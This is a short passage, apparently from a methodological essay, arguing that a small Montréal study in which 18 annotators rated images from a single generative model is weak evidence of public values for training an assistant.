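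Ratings are good general evidence of public values only if the images themselves had very little influence on them. A developer who trains an assistant on the ratings will probably not know which pictures people saw, what weather they showed or which model generated them, and so can't correct for these effects. A finding such as "people in this city value shade" might be safe to use if it held up when people were given written descriptions, photographs and pictures from several generators. The Montréal ratings don't meet that standard, because they come from 18 people comparing pictures from a single model. They are evidence of which of those pictures the annotators preferred, and a developer should use them for little beyond generating similar pictures.
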